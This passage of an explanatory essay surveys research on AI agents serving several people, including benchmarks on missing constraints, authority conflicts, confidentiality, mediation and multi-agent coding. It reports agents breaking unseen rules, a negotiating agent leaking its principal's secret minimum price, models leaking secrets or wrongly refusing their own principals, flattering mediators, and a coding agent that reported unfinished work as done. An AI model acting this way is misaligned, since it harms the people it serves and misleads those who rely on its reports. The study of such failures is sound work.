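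A human worker whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it. Custom adds an implied term that workers should not break things, and the worker's relationships help enforce it, because a careless worker may have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Giving the robot a list of customs would not produce the same result, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, delivering them quickly matters more than protecting the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what norms require in a particular case.

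Language models have come some way towards this since 2018, because they learn from a vast amount of text about how people behave. An agent drafting the guideline would not need to be told that patients' names stay out of it. Local customs are harder for an agent to know. If the charity never criticises a manufacturer by name, that rule may exist only in the sponsor's head. The lawyer also has a reason to point out an omission that the contract doesn't oblige anyone to mention, because the lawyer's firm hopes for more business from the charity. An agent has no future fees at stake, so the parties have to rely on its training and on its willingness to ask.

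### What agents do with the gaps

Unstated limits cause agents a different problem from the unclear goals discussed earlier. Huang and colleagues also removed or blurred the constraints in their tasks, such as rules about which files the agent may open. With the constraints missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but none of these runs succeeded because each broke at least one rule. When the rules were present but ambiguous, the success rate was 33.7%. Agents rarely asked about constraints, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success from zero to only 3.2%.

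The test was harsh because the researchers supplied tools that tempted the agents to break the rules, then scored them on rules the agents had not seen. Human workers might have broken some of them too, but no humans took the test. The pattern is still worrying because work that breaks an unseen rule looks finished, whereas an agent that doesn't know the goal often produces nothing usable, and somebody notices. For example, if the hospital shared its incident reports as background only and nobody told the agent, the agent could write an excellent chapter that quotes them.

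GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth of five on average when the instructions had gaps. A team choosing a model for the guideline should therefore test it on a realistic, incomplete brief.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed important details from programming, office and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. To measure how much asking questions helps, they gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing details. Without asking, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete tool-use tasks. This rose to 78% when it could ask questions, compared with 100% on the original tasks, so asking recovered more than half of the loss.

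The models again differed greatly in how often they asked. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, though it had the highest success rate without asking, at 79%. An agent can sometimes find a missing detail by searching its surroundings, and a codebase gives it a lot to search. As with ambiguous goals, agents could overlook vague wording such as "the file", when leaving the detail out might have alerted them. Leaving the entry under "home pumps" blank would therefore probably be safer than writing "home pumps where appropriate".

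The questions were often poor. The most common fault was packing several questions into one, and a judging model flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that included questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes another way to train agents to ask better questions, by rewarding them for recovering the missing information.

### Briefing an agent and briefing a colleague

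People who expect an agent to miss the unwritten terms try to write them down. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to choose a project lasting several months and brief a new human colleague and a new AI team member on it. They had 20 minutes for each brief. Their briefs averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

Participants gave the human a "compass", meaning a goal, the reasons for it and some open questions, and trusted them to fill in what was left unstated. They gave the AI "railway tracks". All of them prescribed its outputs in detail, half told it which sources to use, and many made it stop and report at set points. One wanted it to wait for approval of the search criteria before starting a literature review. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain,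 while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

The participants never gave their briefs to an AI, so the study shows what experienced users believed agents needed, not whether the extra 171 words helped. They all worked at one company and had the models of 2025 in mind. The results on missing constraints suggest they were right to spell out limits. But a brief twice as long is still incomplete, and it may commit to details the writer has not thought through. The participants hoped an ideal AI collaborator would instead examine the goals at the outset, point out ambiguities and object to unclear requests.

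A longer brief has another drawback in a group. In writing 346 words for the agent, the editor will settle many questions that the lawyer and the clinical lead have never discussed. The editor should show them the brief before the agent starts, which uses up some of the time saved by delegating.

### When to ask and when to act

An agent that notices a gap has to choose between asking and guessing. Here is a simple way to think about the choice, with invented numbers as an illustration. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is wrong, *R* the hours of rework that a wrong guess causes, and *c* the hours that an interruption costs. Guessing costs *p* × *R* hours on average, so the agent should ask when

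*p* × *R* > *c*.

Suppose the agent is unsure whether the chapter on alarms should cover home pumps. Its guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess means 10 hours of rework, and interrupting someone to ask takes up 1.5 hours. Guessing leads to an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours of rework, so asking saves half an hour on average. With these figures, asking saves time whenever the chance of error is above 15%.

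Asking comes out ahead by only a small margin, and that assumes the answer settles the matter. If one answer in three is too vague to use, asking prevents only two thirds of the expected rework, or about 1.3 hours, so the agent should guess. If seven of the 10 hours of rework are redrafting, which the agent can do with almost no effort, a wrong guess takes up only three hours of people's time. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.6 hours, and it is better to write the chapter and show it to somebody. The librarians who changed their minds on seeing a prototype are another reason to do so. None of this applies to a mistake that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential incident report to a manufacturer.

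Agents already respond to how disruptive an interruption would be if someone tells them. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 300 trials of the tool-use tasks under each of four descriptions of the user. The model completed 39.3% of the intermediate steps when it had no user to ask.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in steps completed (percentage points) |
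|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions produced most of the improvement. Increasing the number from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points, so a team whose experts are short of time can discourage questions a little without losing much. The agent was also fairly good at judging which missing details mattered. On average, it asked 0.99 times per trial when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 times when it could infer the detail and the user was busy.

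With four parties, asking everyone takes 4 × 1.5 = 6 hours. A guess has to suit all four, so if each has an independent 20% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. At 10 hours per correction, guessing leads to an average of 5.9 hours of rework, almost the same as asking. If all four must also spend an hour each rereading the chapter after a correction, the rework rises to 14 hours and the average to 8.3, so the agent should ask.

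Real parties' objections are not independent. If all four would object to the same things, the chance that anyone objects stays at 20%, and the agent needs to ask only one of them. If the lawyer is far more likely to object than the others, the agent should ask the lawyer first. A record of who cares about what, like the one WinWin produces, could therefore save many hours of interruptions. The agent can also save minor questions for the weekly meeting, when the parties have already stopped their other work.

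A clinical lead working alone with the agent would handle both the interruptions and the rework, and could choose how often to be interrupted. In the group, the lawyer loses 1.5 hours to save the editor 10 hours of rework, and may reasonably prefer that the agent guess. The group can prevent this dispute by agreeing beforehand who must answer which kinds of question, and how quickly. They also need to plan for conflicting answers, or they could spend six hours replying to the agent and still not know whether home pumps are in scope.

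## Deciding between conflicting instructions

In week six, the clinical lead tells the agent to state a maximum rate for a strong painkiller and write that nurses must never exceed it. An hour later, the lawyer tells it to write that nurses should not normally exceed it. Asking what they meant won't help, because both instructions are clear. Since both people are entitled to give them, somebody has to choose, or the group has to find wording that both can accept.

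### How people settle it

Many conflicts end quickly because one person has the authority to decide. The clinical lead decides dose limits, and the lawyer decides disclaimers. This works less well here because the sentence is both a dose limit and a legal risk.

Groups also fall back on rank and follow the more senior person's instruction. This is fast and predictable, but the senior person may know the least about the question. The sponsor, for example, has paid for the guideline but has never set up a pump. Rank is also unclear between organisations, because the charity can dismiss the law firm but cannot give orders to the hospital.

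Two people in the same company who disagree can take the question to a manager above them both. The four parties have no common manager, so they would have to name someone beforehand to decide, such as the charity's medical director. That person would have heard less of the argument than anyone else involved.

A compromise can be worse than either original instruction. If the guideline says "rarely exceed" the limit, a nurse at three in the morning can't tell whether to exceed it. The reasons behind the demands may suggest something better, as with the sponsor's leaflet on home pumps. If the lawyer mainly worries about the unusual patient who needs more, the guideline can keep the firm limit and let a consultant approve exceptions in writing.

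When the parties can't find such a solution themselves, a mediator, a neutral third person with no power to impose a result, may help. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes the job as preventing the conflict from escalating, clearing up miscommunication and moving people away from unreasonable demands. Mediators often do better if they first talk to each side alone. But in a survey of more than 1,000 mediators cited in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 34% held no substantive talks before the session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

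### Built for one user

An agent could apply any of these methods if it knew who owned what and who outranked whom, but chat models have no built-in place for that information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the format of the training data, which has one role for the system's general instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. When several people share an assistant, the software usually puts all their messages into the single user role with names attached, in the same form as a message from one person quoting several others.

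Training objectives reinforce this design. Developers first train a model to produce one good reply to a given conversation. They then usually train a second model to score replies, using pairs in which a person preferred one reply to the other. The score, *r*(*x*, *y*), is a single number for reply *y* to conversation *x*, so it can't show that the clinical lead would welcome a reply and the lawyer would reject it. It is closer to an average of the preferences of the people who made the comparisons.

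Models can still tell people apart to some extent because the names and job titles are in the text, but the format doesn't specify whose instruction should take priority.

### Weights and precedence

Yang and colleagues describe the task of serving *n* people as choosing the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

provided that the rules allow *a*. The utility *U*ᵢ(*a*) measures how well the action serves person *i*, given that person's role and private information. The weight *w*ᵢ determines how much that person's utility counts. The rules come in two kinds. Precedence rules forbid the agent to satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Access rules forbid it to reveal private information to anyone without permission to see it.

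Suppose the guideline is almost ready in week ten. The charity could launch it now, or delay for a month while the hospital checks the dose tables again. The editor is happy with either, and the other three put these values on the options:

| Option | Sponsor | Clinical lead | Lawyer | Total with equal weights | Total with the sponsor's weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 35 |
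| Delay | 4 | 9 | 8 | 21 | 29 |

With equal weights, delaying beats launching by 21 to 15. If the sponsor's weight is tripled, launching wins by 35 to 29, and any sponsor weight above 2 is enough to flip the result. The guideline and everybody's wishes are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the weights. Someone with the standing to set the weights must therefore do so and answer for the outcome. An agent that chose them itself would be making the decision while appearing only to do the arithmetic.

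The ways people settle conflicts correspond to different settings of the formula. Ownership gives the clinical lead a large weight on doses and a small one on disclaimers. Strict rank makes the senior person's weight so large that other people's preferences matter only when that person is indifferent. A veto removes an option regardless of the weights. If the hospital may forbid publishing unchecked dose tables, the rules exclude launching now.

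The formula also assumes that a 10 from the sponsor represents the same benefit as a 10 from the lawyer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls this kind of comparison questionable and warns that it may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. A clinical lead working alone would have no weights to negotiate and nobody to mislead, but would still have to choose between an earlier launch and a safer one.

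### Why people exaggerate

Now suppose the editor suggests a third option, launching on time without the dose tables and adding them a month later. The sponsor values this at 8, and the clinical lead and the lawyer at 7 each. With equal weights, it scores 22 and narrowly beats delay. With the sponsor's weight tripled, it also wins, by 38 to 35.

The lawyer still slightly prefers delay, and can get it by claiming that the new compromise is worth only 4. The compromise's total then drops to 19, and delay wins with 21. The sponsor can respond by claiming that delay is worth nothing, which cuts delay's total to 17 and makes the compromise win again, but by then the scores are a poor guide to what anyone wants.

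*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot helps a person whose wishes it must learn from the person's behaviour. A single person benefits from teaching the robot accurately, but when the robot serves several people, each may gain by misrepresenting their wishes.

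Their proof builds on a 1973 theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard. They call a method of deciding "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. When people care much more about what the robot does afterwards than about the demonstrations, a method that leaves nothing to chance is straightforward only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets a single person choose. Adding chance helps little, because a straightforward method must then be a lottery over methods of similar kinds.

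The parties can therefore hold a majority vote between launching and delaying, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. With three options, they must either let one person decide or accept that someone may sometimes gain by misreporting. Asking for rankings instead of scores would stop the lawyer from inflating a score, but the theorem applies to rankings too. The theorem doesn't show that people will lie, or how often they'll have the chance. The lawyer needed a fair idea of the others' scores to know which lie would work.

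People have less reason to misreport what they want when they experience the results themselves. In one of the paper's models, people first take turns operating the robot, and each person receives the results of their own choices. The robot acts for the whole group only afterwards, so anyone who pretends to want something else gets that instead during their own turns. If everyone values every option below 1 and values their favourite more than 0.1 above their next choice, slightly more than 20 rounds each are enough to make honesty the best strategy under a simple vote.

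Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a sense of the effect's size in a follow-up with the same main title. With three voters and three options, a voter could gain by misreporting for a third of possible preferences when the vote had no direct consequences for that voter. The share fell to a ninth when the direct consequences mattered as much as the robot's later action.

The guideline's parties could use the idea without the mathematics. If the lawyer insists on a month's delay, the group can ask the law firm to spend a day of that month checking the tables for legal problems. A party that only wanted to appear cautious would probably drop the demand.

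### How well agents follow the rules

Once the parties have decided who has authority over what, an agent still has to apply the rules correctly. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on this with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. The benchmark fixes the utilities, weights and rules in advance, so it measures how well an agent follows rules, not whether it can make good ones.

In the first of its three scenarios, the model receives instructions from 2 to 10 people with different levels of authority. A chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and post about it on a personal blog. The model has to select the valid instructions, and a separate test checks whether it carries them out. In the second, the model guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database. It has to serve the people on an authorised list and refuse everyone else, some of whom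 claim authority they don't have or apply pressure. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that suits every required attendee.

The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
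| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

The better models usually recognised which instruction should take priority, but conflict still made their work less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% when people's requests agreed to 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3's fell by only three points and Qwen3.5-397B's by about ten. Removing the conflict by showing models only the instructions of the person in charge did not always help. Of four older models tested, two improved, GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 7.1 points.

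In another variation, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, apparently because it relied partly on job titles. A team whose junior pharmacist owns the dose tables should check whether its agent does the same.

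Many models either kept secrets or helped the people entitled to them, but did not do both well. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked a secret, but it failed to give authorised people what they asked for about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but leaked much more. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, so a model can do both reasonably well. Models also tended to protect secrets less well as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A short trial before the project would not reveal this decline.

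All four models tested served authorised people better without other speakers in the conversation, and GPT-5.2 improved by 39.2 points. But GPT-5.2 also leaked the secret in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the person trying to extract it, compared with none when others were present. A group chat is therefore a poor test of what an agent will tell one person privately.

Meetings were the hardest scenario. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when people stated all their constraints at the start and 75.0% when they revealed some only on request. Llama-3-70B, an older model, once announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 after a required attendee had said they couldn't attend then. Success also fell as groups grew. When one organiser spoke for everybody and the constraints stayed the same, four models scored 15 to 32 points higher. Models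 seem to have more trouble keeping track of several people than solving the timetable.

A language model simulated the people in the second and third scenarios. When the researchers swapped in a weaker simulator, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, so the 80.1% is better for comparing models than for predicting how an agent would do with a real team. The cases do appear realistic, since crowd workers rated 60 of them 4.18 out of 5 on average for plausibility. They gave 4.67 when asked whether the response shown really broke the stated policy or missed the goal. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and later ones may well do better.

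Good scores on this test would not justify giving an agent an organisation chart and letting it settle disputes. Yang and colleagues say the fixed hierarchy is a feature of the test, not a recommendation. They argue that in real use, authority should come from ownership, delegation and consent, and people should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

### Agents that take a side

Each party might prefer its own agent. The charity might also send its agent to negotiate with a pump manufacturer for permission to reprint diagrams. Such an agent has one principal but spends much of its time talking to someone with different interests, so a habit of helping whoever is speaking becomes a fault.

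*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations. In one example, a woman is selling a car for $15,000. She tells her agent that she would accept $12,000 but that it must keep this secret. A buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, take it or leave it. The agent gives in, accepting $500 less than her minimum, and weakens her position further by adding that she is "pretty motivated".

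The benchmark also covers secrets that end up in documents the agent drafts, and third parties' confidential information. In a final category, the agent fails if it refuses a reasonable request from its own principal. Without that category, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Of the 13 models, nine failed in fewer than 20% of runs, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one was in between. On the core conversations, the three worst models, which included GPT-5, leaked information in only 3% of runs but failed to follow legitimate instructions in 67%. The nine better models made the two kinds of mistake about equally often.

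Li and Shi wrote a set of loyalty rules for the agents, based on the premise that the other side is a stranger whose urgency may be a tactic. As a side effect, agents began to treat their own principals as strangers. In a small test, an agent with the rules wrongly refused its principal in 9 of 12 conversations. When the researchers labelled each message to show whether the agent was addressing its principal or an outsider, the number fell to 3. A team could add such labels with little effort, and they supply some of the information that the one-user format leaves out.

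Neither the rules nor further training reduced leaks and refusals at the same time. Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, which seems too strong. Their training experiments used small models, and GLM-5.3 did fairly well on both in Muses-Bench, though it had an explicit list of authorised people to consult. The opponents in PrincipalBench were also language models, and a skilled human negotiator might extract more information. Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents for negotiating bills and complaints.

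### AI systems as mediators

An agent can also help the parties reach an agreement, so that nobody has to overrule anyone. The strongest evidence for this comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, designed it as a "caucus mediator", one who hears each person privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. It works as follows:

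1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule that counts everyone equally combines the predictions.
4. The participants rank the leading statements and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the participants rank the new versions.

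The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so we can't infer from this how the system compares with professional mediators.

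Mediation also brought people's views closer together. The gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, which the researchers used to measure agreement, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. There was some sign of the same convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the private mediation process may have contributed as much as the AI.

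The system gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views about that much weight, and the statements revised after the criticisms gave them 36%. The main results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

These people were discussing public policy questions, such as the voting age, and didn't have to act on the statements they endorsed. The hospital will have to follow the guideline's dose limit. The system also doesn't check facts, so it wouldn't catch the mistake if four people agreed on a dangerous dose.

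Critics have also questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The voting rule's equal weights are one such choice. Volpe's objection has less force for a project that must end with one text, but a mediator designed to win approval could still produce another sentence like the one about "safe practice", which everybody endorsed because it had two meanings.

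*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* also points out that participants in private mediation who never meet don't build trust in each other, which may hinder them when they have to carry out what they agreed. A faster mediator doesn't save participants much effort either. *Habermolt* (2026), which explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, notes that without them people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. A clinical lead with four hours a week would soon notice the time this takes.

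A heated dispute between two people is a harder test than a policy discussion. Hale and Gratch had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel with a buyer over a basketball shirt, a refund and two hostile reviews. GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator and some had none.

After the AI mediator intervened, negative emotion in the sellers' messages, as scored by another model, fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators produced no significant change. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. A typical suggestion was that the buyer return the shirt for a full refund and that both sides rewrite their reviews.

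The AI mediator did not clearly produce more settlements. Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with no mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of mediator could also see how much each side valued each issue. The parties to the guideline would have to supply that information themselves, and they have the same reasons to distort it as when they scored the launch date.

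Bergen and Kraus compared an AI system with professional mediators, but only at preparing one person for a negotiation. In their first study, 38 students talked for 8 to 10 minutes about a quarrel between flatmates over chores, guests and noise. Both the AI system and the professionals increased the students' trust and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone. The AI system, based on GPT-4o, estimated the students' preferences more accurately.

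The AI also flattered the students. About 37% of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before after talking to the AI, but less important after talking to a professional. With so few students, this is only weak evidence, but a party who hears mostly agreement beforehand may well be less willing to make concessions. New instructions for the AI to challenge vague answers and raise the other side's view reduced the share of messages containing affirmation to 17%.

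For the painkiller, an agent could press the clinical lead and the lawyer separately about each other's concerns. It might learn that the lawyer is thinking of the unusual patient, and propose the firm limit with an exception if a consultant gives one in writing. If either rejects that, the agent should leave the sentence undecided and send both versions, with the reasons for each, to the person the parties named to break ties.

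## Dividing the work so that the parts fit

Once the parties know what the guideline will cover and who settles their disputes, they can divide up the chapters. Chapters that are each sound can still conflict, as with the two lists of high-risk drugs. They can also use different units. If the chapter on doses gives rates in micrograms per kilogram per minute and the chapter on alarms gives them in millilitres per hour, a nurse has to convert between them during an emergency.

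### Interfaces, owners and informal talk

If the parties divide the guideline by chapter, each writer can work for days without consulting anyone, but the chapters may end up with different definitions. If they divide it by skill, the clinical lead writes every sentence about doses, which keeps the doses consistent but brings several people into each chapter. If they divide it by stage, one person drafts, another checks and a third edits, but each has to wait for the one before. A good division usually gives closely related decisions to the same person.

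Some matters will still affect more than one part. People handle the ones they can foresee with an interface, an agreement about what one part provides to the others. In software, an interface gives a function's name, the information it needs and the form of its output, so programmers can use it without reading its code. The guideline's interfaces might be a list of high-risk drugs and a rule about units. The lawyer could then use the list to write about accidents involving these drugs before the clinical lead has finished the chapter on them.

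Each part and each interface also needs an owner, the person who may change it or must approve changes to it. If nobody owns the drug list, two writers may each add a drug to their own copy.

Informal talk helps people deal with problems that nobody foresaw and nobody would have called a meeting about. For example, the clinical lead might mention over coffee that a manufacturer has renamed one of its alarms, and the editor might realise that three chapters use the old name.

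The number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the group. Among *n* participants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the four parties and their agent make 10. If the charity adds a pharmacist, a patient representative and a pump engineer, there are eight participants and 28 pairs. If everyone goes through the editor, only seven of those pairs need to talk, but the editor must then understand every question well enough to pass it on.

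### What happened in software teams

Software companies have the best records of how divided work fits together. Kraut and Streeter surveyed 750 people at a company that made telephone software and received usable answers from 563 of them, on 65 projects. Respondents rated each way of coordinating for how much their project used it and how valuable it was. Kraut and Streeter reported the results in *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development* (1991) and published a revised account as *Coordination in Software Development* (1995).

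People tend to think well of the methods they use, so Kraut and Streeter looked for methods that people valued more than their use would predict. These included conversations with colleagues and bosses, and design reviews in which different groups comment on each other's work. Formal procedures for tracking routine information were used more than their value seemed to justify.

Project members were less well informed, and their work was less well coordinated, when the work was technically uncertain or depended heavily on other groups. Information flowed better when members knew many people outside the project, especially if the work was uncertain. However, respondents valued informal communication most on stable, well-understood projects, which fits the theory less well. These findings all come from people's own ratings at one company, so they can't show that talking made the projects succeed.

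Distance makes informal talk rarer. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) cites research in which engineers with offices 30 metres apart communicated almost as rarely as engineers many miles apart. The study itself used records of software changes in two departments of a telecommunications company. In the first, which had sites in Britain, Germany and India, a change took about 5 days on average if everyone involved worked at one site and 12.7 days if they worked at several. In the second, which had sites in the United States and Ireland, the averages were 7 and 18 days.

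A survey of the first department suggests that some of the time went to waiting. Staff waited for distant colleagues about as often as for local ones, roughly twice a month, but for an average of 2.4 days instead of 0.9. Changes that crossed sites also involved more people than comparable changes at one site, and the number of people was strongly related to the time a change took. Distance may therefore slow work partly by increasing the number of people staff have to consult.

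Better plans help only up to a point. *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (1999), a case study of a project spread over several sites, found that putting the components together was the hardest part. Detailed specifications helped somewhat, but people also needed ways to talk spontaneously when something unexpected came up. *Coordination in large-scale software teams* (Begel, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009), a survey of 775 Microsoft engineers, found that the engineers coordinated most often about schedules and features, not code or interfaces.

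### Whether the right people talk

A team can talk a great deal and still miss the conversations it needs. Researchers measure this with socio-technical congruence, which compares the communication a project requires with the communication that takes place. They first list which tasks depend on each other and who works on each task. Two people need to communicate if their tasks depend on each other. In its simplest form, the measure is then

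congruence = (pairs who need to communicate and do) / (pairs who need to communicate).

Suppose 9 of the 28 pairs in the enlarged guideline project need to communicate. Messages and meeting notes show 12 pairs in contact, but only 6 of these are among the 9, so congruence is 6/9, or 67%. One of the 3 missing pairs might be the pharmacist, who sets the maximum doses, and the engineer, who knows whether the pumps can enforce them.

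*Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* cites earlier research in which teams with high congruence fixed software defects faster. The original measure of congruence treated all links between people alike, however often they talked. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) studied two large projects at two companies and found significantly more software failures where developers had not coordinated as the work required. Difficult parts of a product might cause both the coordination gaps and the failures, so the relationship may not be entirely causal.

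An agent could do this comparison for the guideline by reading the drafts, working out which chapters depend on each other and checking who has been in contact. It could then suggest that the pharmacist phone the engineer.

### Two coding agents on one program

Software is also a good place to test whether agents can divide work among themselves, because automatic tests show whether the finished parts fit. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. For example, one agent changes how the program saves images while the other adds backups to the same process.

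The two features in each task are compatible, since the researchers wrote joint solutions that passed all the tests. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting solutions too.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the partner receives the message before its next step. When both have finished, the researchers merge their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

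Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Larger groups did worse. In a small experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may reflect having more parts that can fail. If each extra agent added one feature, and features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual drop was steeper, as we would expect if the additional pairings also caused failures.

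### Where to edit and what to build

The agents used up to 20% of their steps to communicate, but pairs that could exchange messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes alter the same lines in different ways. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often.

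Khatua and colleagues explain the puzzle by separating agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. In one of their cases, two agents successfully divided the lines of code but never discussed which values their code should use, and the task failed. Two writers could make the same mistake with the guideline if one took pages 1 to 20 and the other took pages 21 to 40. They would not overwrite each other's work, but they would still not have agreed on the units for doses.

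The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. In 42%, one agent clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. They call this a failure of expectation. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working in a separate copy, so it could not have known. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as when an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and received no reply.

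Successful pairs made more specific agreements. Both agents confirmed who would do what, or they assigned exact ranges of lines. Sometimes one agent set out two complete plans, so its partner only had to choose between them. Such exchanges were rare, but they arose without any special instructions.

### Newer models and faulty tests

These results come from 2025 models, and some of the tasks were unfair. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and rejected 183 of the 652 tasks. Some rejected tasks named a setting "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the tests. Others required an error message to contain exact words that were not in the instructions.

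The faults in the tasks affect single agents too, so they don't explain why agents do worse when they divide the work as equals. With the newer GPT-5.5, a single agent succeeded on 55.5% of all 652 tasks and two equal partners on 50.5%. Without the rejected tasks, the figures rise to 66.3% and 59.1%, which widens the gap from 5.0 to 7.2 percentage points. A GPT-5.5 team with one agent in charge did better than a single agent, succeeding on 61.8% of all the tasks and 74.4% of the valid ones.

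Equal partners therefore lost much less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5, though the two sets of runs may differ in more than the model. The loss persists in some newer models. On 47 valid tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times when two instances of it worked as ordinary partners.

### Working at the same time or in turn

Agents in CooperBench know that they have a partner, but in a large organisation, two people may send agents to change the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 155 pairs of requests.

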